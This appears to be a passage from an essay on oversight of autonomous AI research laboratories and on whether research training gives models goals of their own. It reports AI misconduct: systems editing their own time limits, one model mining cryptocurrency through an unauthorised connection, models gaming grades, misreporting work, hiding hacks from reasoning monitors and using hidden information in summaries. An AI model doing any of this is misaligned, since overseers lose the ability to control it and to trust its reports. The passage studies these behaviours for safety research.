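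The agent had 36 hours available but declared its search complete after 17, and the researchers ended the campaign at 20.8 hours. In Reed and colleagues' experience, agents often stop too early, and their framework includes mechanisms to keep a campaign going. In this case, at least, the system's designers pushed for a longer run.

If a goal is frozen, a mistake in choosing it affects the whole campaign. Another agent searched for sequences of pulses that protect fragile quantum states, and it scored about ten million candidates in 16 hours, too many for a person to approve one by one. The sequence with the best score had an error about 750 times smaller than a published benchmark's, but it did worse than the benchmark when the simulation included modest random differences between the particles. A lower-scoring sequence beat the benchmark in every condition tested. The researchers could tell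 the two apart because they had required robustness tests as well as the main score, and the agent itself warned that the score had stopped tracking practical usefulness.

People also contributed during these runs. A short instruction to consult the literature got the pulse search past a plateau, and in a project to design a microwave device, the researchers twice corrected the agent's physics.

Much of the review took place at the end. An audit of the magnetic resonance campaign rejected the agent's claim to have replicated its best result. The record precision of 0.97 Hz came from one of ten runs at identical settings, and the median of those runs was 1.47 Hz. Across their projects, Reed and colleagues found that checking the agents' work had generally replaced technical implementation as the slowest part of the research. This supports the claim that human review becomes the bottleneck,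 but counts against the claim that laboratories then remove it, since they kept the review. One reason they kept it is that most journals accept only human authors, who have to answer for the results.

### What reviewers catch and miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. It matters most under step approval, where nearly every proposal is fine. If one proposal in 100 is bad, a reviewer who reviews 48 a day will see a bad one about every two days, with about 100 good ones in between. *Safe-SDL* warns that a flood of routine information makes operators less vigilant, and that oversight could become "a rubber-stamp function" as systems get faster and more complex.

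*AutoLabs* (2025) offers some direct evidence from laboratory work. It describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a written description of an experiment into instructions for a liquid-dispensing robot. An engineer who knew the robot well worked through five experiments with the system, trying to make each protocol as accurate as possible. The engineer's corrections improved most of the protocols, especially where the system had made conceptual mistakes or miscalculated a quantity.

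But the engineer also missed errors. In one experiment the agent left out the stirring speed, and in another it gave stirring and capping instructions for the wrong plates. *AutoLabs* suggests that experts can easily overlook such details when they are concentrating on the chemicals. A missing instruction is particularly hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

Three data scientists and software engineers also worked with the agent. They answered its questions but did not volunteer corrections. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the resulting protocols were less accurate than those the agent produced when an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. A person in the loop can therefore make the result worse if they don't know the subject.

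This was a small test with one expert, and the language models date from 2024 and early 2025. It also doesn't isolate automation bias, because the engineer might have missed the stirring speed in a colleague's protocol too. Isolating it would require experts to review the same faulty protocols, with half the experts believing that a colleague had written them.

Software was better suited to some of these details. When *AutoLabs* added a separate automatic check for each common type of mistake, the agent's procedures generally became more accurate. A laboratory that replaces step approval with good automatic checks may therefore lose less protection than it expects. Its staff could use the time saved for decisions that need judgement, such as whether to count a failed measurement as a bad result.

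### Drift or a resting point?

Replacing approval of each step with approval of a whole campaign is a form of drift, because it gives the system wider authority. But it also removes most of the pressure from delay. For a campaign of twenty 15-minute measurements, a five-minute approval takes up only 1.6 per cent of the 305-minute total, so the laboratory would gain little by abolishing that approval as well.

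The system still sits idle if a campaign ends while everyone is away. The simple remedy is to allow more measurements per campaign. An eight-hour night needs 32, and a weekend from six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning needs 252. Delay therefore pushes laboratories toward campaigns that last as long as their longest absence, but making them longer than that gains little. In sciences where experiments are slow, people can even continue to approve each step.

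The timing of review therefore looks fairly stable, but the limits themselves look less stable. Researchers change their minds about what they want to measure, as the researcher in Liu and colleagues' study did within 20 minutes, and fixed limits hinder exploration. The limits may therefore loosen gradually, as in the example of purchase approvals. A quick, recorded way to amend a campaign would help, because people would have less reason to bypass the process and could see how far the limits had moved. It is too early to tell whether the limits will loosen, because the systems are new and the studies cover campaigns of hours or days, mostly run by the groups that built the systems.

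Campaign approval also has a weakness that faster reviews would not fix. If researchers approve an objective the agent wrote without reading it, the agent has in effect chosen part of the goal. In Liu and colleagues' system, the agent drafts the limits from the researcher's requirements, and the researcher approves the draft. In the flow-chemistry campaign, the operator asked for greener conditions, and the agent wrote the formula that defined them, with penalties for the amounts of catalyst and reagents and for the dose of light. The formula was probably a good choice, since it resembled ones that people had designed for earlier campaigns. But most researchers in the 2023 survey wanted to keep setting objectives themselves.

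## Does research training give a system goals beyond the experiment?

A chemist can write the objective herself and approve every limit, but the controller may still pursue a different goal if it acquired one in training. The fifth claim in the case for drift is that research systems will develop such goals. Evidence that systems are getting better at research can't settle this, because the claim is about their goals, not their ability.

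### Skill and disposition

Skill at research is the ability to get the result someone asks for, while a disposition to pursue goals outside the task is a tendency to work toward some other result, whatever the assignment. The strongest conclusion of the argument for drift depends on this disposition, because a general system with wide authority could still work only on the assigned problem. Such a system could do damage, but in a campaign with a fixed budget and a clear end, it would have little reason to resist people taking back its authority.

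Skill alone can produce a lot of persistence. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold and bind to a target, over several rounds of real experiments. Tests against several targets at once showed that many designs also bound to the wrong targets. The agents worked out the cause from raw sequencing data and switched to other families of structures. They kept working toward a selective binder after a setback, so in Soares's behaviourist sense they wanted one, but this was also what the researchers wanted from them.

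Changing the assignment helps show whether a controller's behavior serves its assigned task or a goal of its own. Suppose a controller keeps reserving the X-ray instrument during a search for high yield. If the chemist then gives it a task with no X-ray work and it still reserves the instrument, the new task can't explain the behavior, but a habit copied from training examples might. If the booking system refused the request, a controller acting from habit would probably stop trying, while one with a goal would look for another way to get instrument time.

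Some bad tendencies appear across many tasks without being goals. *Why do models task game* examined models that misrepresent their own work, mainly DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their written reasoning often contained no plan to deceive, only a remark that it was time to summarise. Across many models, those that cheated more on agentic tasks also more often invented answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. The study treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff, and notes that developers' priorities might explain both behaviours. A model with such a tendency could give a laboratory unreliable reports in every campaign without having any aim of its own.

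### A finished model in the loop

Most of the language models that now choose experiments have already been trained by a company, and their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while the laboratory uses them. When GPT-5.1 planned a new batch in the Liverpool catalyst search, it received the earlier results as text in its input.

An experiment therefore can't reinforce anything in a finished model, but selection can still happen through the people who choose and configure it. Suppose a laboratory tries five models and keeps the one with the highest reported yields. If one of the five tends to describe failed runs too favourably, the laboratory may well pick it. This kind of selection is weak because it can only choose among existing tendencies, and one choice among five carries at most log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits of information. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can adjust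 billions of weights over many thousands of trials.

Stored notes are an intermediate case. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that turns feedback from its runs into reusable experience without training, and tests it on tasks such as pouring liquids and regulating acidity with a robot. If such a system kept the notes that preceded high scores, it might keep one advising it to leave out failed measurements, for the same reason that training would reinforce that habit. A person can at least read and delete a note, which isn't possible with a habit stored in a model's weights.

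Notes can also preserve mistakes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, warns that a fabricated result has to pass a closed loop's checks only once to be stored and then treated as established in later runs.

A finished model may also have unwanted goals from its developer's training. The laboratory's loop would not have created those goals, but wider authority would give the model more opportunity to act on them.

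### Training on experimental results

A developer can use laboratory results to change a model's weights in two ways. One is to train the model to predict the results. *WeightLoop* (2026) uses measurements to correct the weights of scientific prediction models in cell biology, earthquake monitoring, weather and fluid dynamics. An accurate forecast counts equally whether the result is good or bad, so this training does not push the model to bring about any particular result.

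The other way is to reward the model when the result is good. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever the model did before the high score, including things the developer never noticed. A sound idea about chemistry and a badly calibrated instrument can both raise the measured yield, and a reward based on that yield alone doesn't depend on which one caused the increase.

Periodic Labs intends to use both methods. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, a company profile from June 2026, the company further trains a language model on its own simulations and experiments, and plans to use measured outcomes as the reward. The company says "nature is our RL environment", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. Pandey's *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* gives an example from inside the company, which might train a model on condensed-matter physics and then reward it for materials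 with a higher critical temperature, the temperature below which a material superconducts. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* reports that Radical AI, another company building automated materials laboratories, has the same aim. Contrary Research's profile covers Periodic's funding, customers and plans, but reports no results from this kind of training.

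The superconductor example also shows how a scoring flaw could arise. In 2023 a material called LK-99 briefly looked like a room-temperature superconductor, partly because an impurity in the samples caused a sharp change in electrical resistance. If the reward is the critical temperature that software infers from the instrument's readings, training would reinforce recipes that produce misleading impurities as well as those that produce real superconductors. The model would have learned a bad way to do its assigned job, which is different from acquiring another goal.

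Physical experiments are also a slow source of rewards. Suppose training takes 10,000 campaigns of twenty experiments each. All 200,000 experiments would take about 56 hours on one machine if each were a one-second simulation, but about 23 years with one robot if each took an hour in a laboratory.

Developers therefore look for substitutes. The CRISPR controller that Edwards and colleagues trained learned from recorded screens. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system that proposes AI research experiments. Testing a proposal means training another model, so a "research world model" predicts the gain, and that prediction determines the reward. The system might learn to write proposals that the predictor overrates, so the method grounds predictions in real experimental records and limits the effect of extreme ones. The method also adds some of the system's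 own proposals to the records with predicted gains instead of real outcomes, so an error could carry over into later training.

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a review published in August, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) consider how AI could learn from slower experiments. They want systems that reason over days to months, check hypotheses with software, laboratory work and clinical evidence, and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. Scientists would choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI would keep reviewing hypotheses against new results and record which hypothesis led to each result.

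The proposal therefore combines a long learning horizon with narrow authority. If the system learns through reinforcement learning, leaving the choice of experiments to scientists won't fully determine which goals it learns. Even without permission to run experiments, a model that is rewarded months later, when an experiment confirms its hypothesis, could learn to propose hypotheses that are easy to confirm, or to describe them in ways that make scientists more likely to pick them.

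### Incidents in 2024, 2025 and 2026

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI described The AI Scientist, a system in which language models proposed machine-learning experiments, wrote and ran the code, and drafted papers about the results. In some cases an experiment exceeded its time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Sakana did not report how often this happened.

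The most likely explanation is a poorly specified task. The system's job was to edit code until it had a finished experiment, and the time limit was keeping it from finishing. The extra time would have gone toward the assigned experiment, so the incident is not evidence of a goal beyond it. The incident also can't show what research training does, because Sakana's system used models that were already trained, and its experiments did not change their weights.

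The second incident happened during training and is harder to explain. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team at Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, a model for programming and other multi-step computer tasks. The model opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted processors from training to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, which the team at first attributed to a possible configuration error or intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs and coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The paper does not report how many episodes were involved.

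Nobody had prompted the model to do any of this, and the tasks did not require it. The team concluded that the actions were "instrumental side effects" of letting the model use tools during reinforcement learning. Computing power is a standard example of an instrumental goal, but the actions were instrumental only if the model had some further use for the power or the money, and the team doesn't identify one in the paper.

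It is hard to see how a scoring flaw could explain the mining, since taking processors away from training would not obviously help a program pass its tests. Loose security explains how the model could do it, but not why it tried. The recurrence across runs would fit a lasting goal, but it would also fit a pattern that the model had picked up from text and code and may have tried occasionally while exploring. If training had been reinforcing the behavior, it should have become more common over time. The team saw no clear pattern in the timing, which is weak evidence against reinforcement. Of the three incidents, this one comes closest to showing a goal beyond the task, but it remains ambiguous, and it involved a general software agent rather than one doing science.

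Dragan and Popa (October 2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had, in rare cases during training, tried to game its grading. The natural explanation is a scoring flaw, because the behavior was aimed at the grade for its assigned task. Google also tested whether Argon would sabotage safety monitoring when tempted to, and it did not.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains how Google's researchers look for goals outside the task. They give a model coding work in real internal codebases for alignment research, where it could, for example, tamper with the software that monitors its reasoning. A model pursuing only the assigned task would have no reason to do this. The test gives much better evidence about a model's disposition than finding that it gamed a grade, although models are increasingly able to recognise that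 they are being tested.

Rewards can also make gaming harder to see. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Argon's safety card on a small training run that was not part of any production model. Training had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Signs of gaming in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with gaming became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks it failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before. A laboratory that penalised its agent for writing about shortcuts might therefore see fewer mentions of them in its logs without any reduction in the shortcuts themselves.

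### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

Developers can respond by changing what training rewards. Outcome supervision scores the final result, while process supervision scores each step. If two mistakes in a mathematics problem cancel out and leave the right answer, the solution gets full marks under outcome supervision but is marked down for both mistakes under process supervision. Uesato and colleagues proposed step-by-step feedback for language models in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues developed the idea in 2023.

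Process supervision doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning long schemes. If training adds up the rewards for all the steps, the model can still learn to take an early step that makes later ones score better. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a remedy called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
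3. Training adds this approval to any immediate reward, and makes the action more or less likely in future.
4. Later rewards affect only later actions.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an action gets credit for

immediate reward + expected later rewards

while under MONA it gets credit for

immediate reward + approval

Suppose an agent first calibrates the instrument that measures yield and then searches for the best recipe. The chemist gives a careful calibration an approval of 0.9, and the search then finds a measured yield of 60 per cent, for a reward of 0.60. A generous calibration looks slightly odd and gets an approval of 0.8, but it inflates the measured yield to 75 per cent, for a reward of 0.75. Ordinary training adds the two rewards and favours the generous calibration, 1.55 to 1.50. MONA compares only the approvals, 0.9 and 0.8, and favours the careful one. If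 the chemist can't tell the calibrations apart and gives both 0.9, MONA's training still doesn't favour the generous one. The chemist therefore doesn't have to detect the trick, as long as the generous calibration doesn't get the higher approval.

MONA still allows planning, because the overseer can consider later results when giving approval. In the ten-family example with three experiments left, a chemist who recognises the value of the diagnostic test would give it an approval of 2. An unrelated sample would total 1.3, so training favours the diagnostic. If she doesn't recognise its value, she might expect 0.6 later hits after either choice. The unrelated sample adds 0.3 hits of its own, so training then favours it by 0.9 to 0.6, and the agent never learns the better plan.

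### Results and costs of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but much higher on separate, high-quality ones. The researchers repeated the comparison with ten random seeds.

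In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never flagged this. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

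The researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information. The monitor therefore may not have caused the hiding. The model probably avoided mentioning nationality before this training, then learned during it to use the information without mentioning it.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. An agent trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in two blocks, while one trained with MONA pushed in one. Adding noise to the approval made it harder for the agent to perform well, but with a somewhat longer horizon it could still do the task without blocking the camera.

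MONA's protection weakened when the approval depended on what happened next. In one version of the loan setting, a frozen copy of the model finished the task and its result served as the approval for the summary, and the hidden use of nationality returned. A laboratory that wanted MONA's protection therefore couldn't base its approval of an early experiment on the campaign's final yield, but it could still show the agent every result and reward each experiment's immediate yield. This is looser than the rule for the Scientist AI, which would never reward a predictor for what follows from its answers.

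MONA's main drawback is lower performance. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with it will, almost by definition, get less measured reward than one trained ordinarily. Some of the lost reward comes from cheating, but some may come from good strategies that no overseer would have predicted. Their example is a move by AlphaGo in 2016 that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. It would have been difficult to teach with MONA. This limitation may be worse for science than for most work, since people build autonomous laboratories partly to find things that chemists wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

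MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that simply returns the expected answers, and the agent still has a reason to make each step look good to whoever approves it. Steps therefore have to be small enough to judge, and an overnight campaign would probably be too large. However, the approvals are part of training and can come from a model of the overseer's judgement, so a chemist would not have to approve every experiment once the agent was at work.

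More importantly for the fifth claim, MONA only removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create. A company that applied it to laboratory training could still be starting from a general model that had picked up an unwanted goal in earlier training, and MONA doesn't guarantee that such a goal will disappear.

### Missing evidence from laboratories

The evidence on goals comes almost entirely from software tasks, and physical loops with strong outside confirmation are rare. *Autonomous Research Agents* counts only nine systems in its sample that close the whole discovery loop. Seven rely on an automatic check, such as running a program. For the eighth, its developers' claim to have closed the loop lacks independent support. The ninth, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO, is the only one with external validation by physical experiment. It predates language-model agents,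 so it can't show how training on laboratory results affects a general model.

The most useful experiment would start with two copies of one language model and reward only one of them for laboratory outcomes. Researchers would then give both copies new campaigns with different objectives, along with chances to do things that don't serve those objectives, such as reserving unneeded instrument time or altering a monitor. If the trained copy took these chances more often, whatever its assigned objective, and looked for another route when the software refused, that would be good evidence that research training had given it a goal of its own. Researchers would train a third copy on approval of each step to test whether MONA prevents such a goal.

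Scoring flaws could still make the result hard to interpret. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a set of environments for testing and building discovery agents, uses verifiers that the agent can't inspect and is meant to prevent shortcuts to the outcome. Off-task behavior there would be harder to attribute to flawed scoring.

The experiment would also have to be large. If the behavior occurred in one campaign in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 campaigns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. One laboratory line would need 41 years to run that many five-day campaigns, so the first good evidence will probably come from computer-based research. Periodic Labs could still run a smaller version with physical experiments if it keeps a copy of its model from before the laboratory rewards begin.
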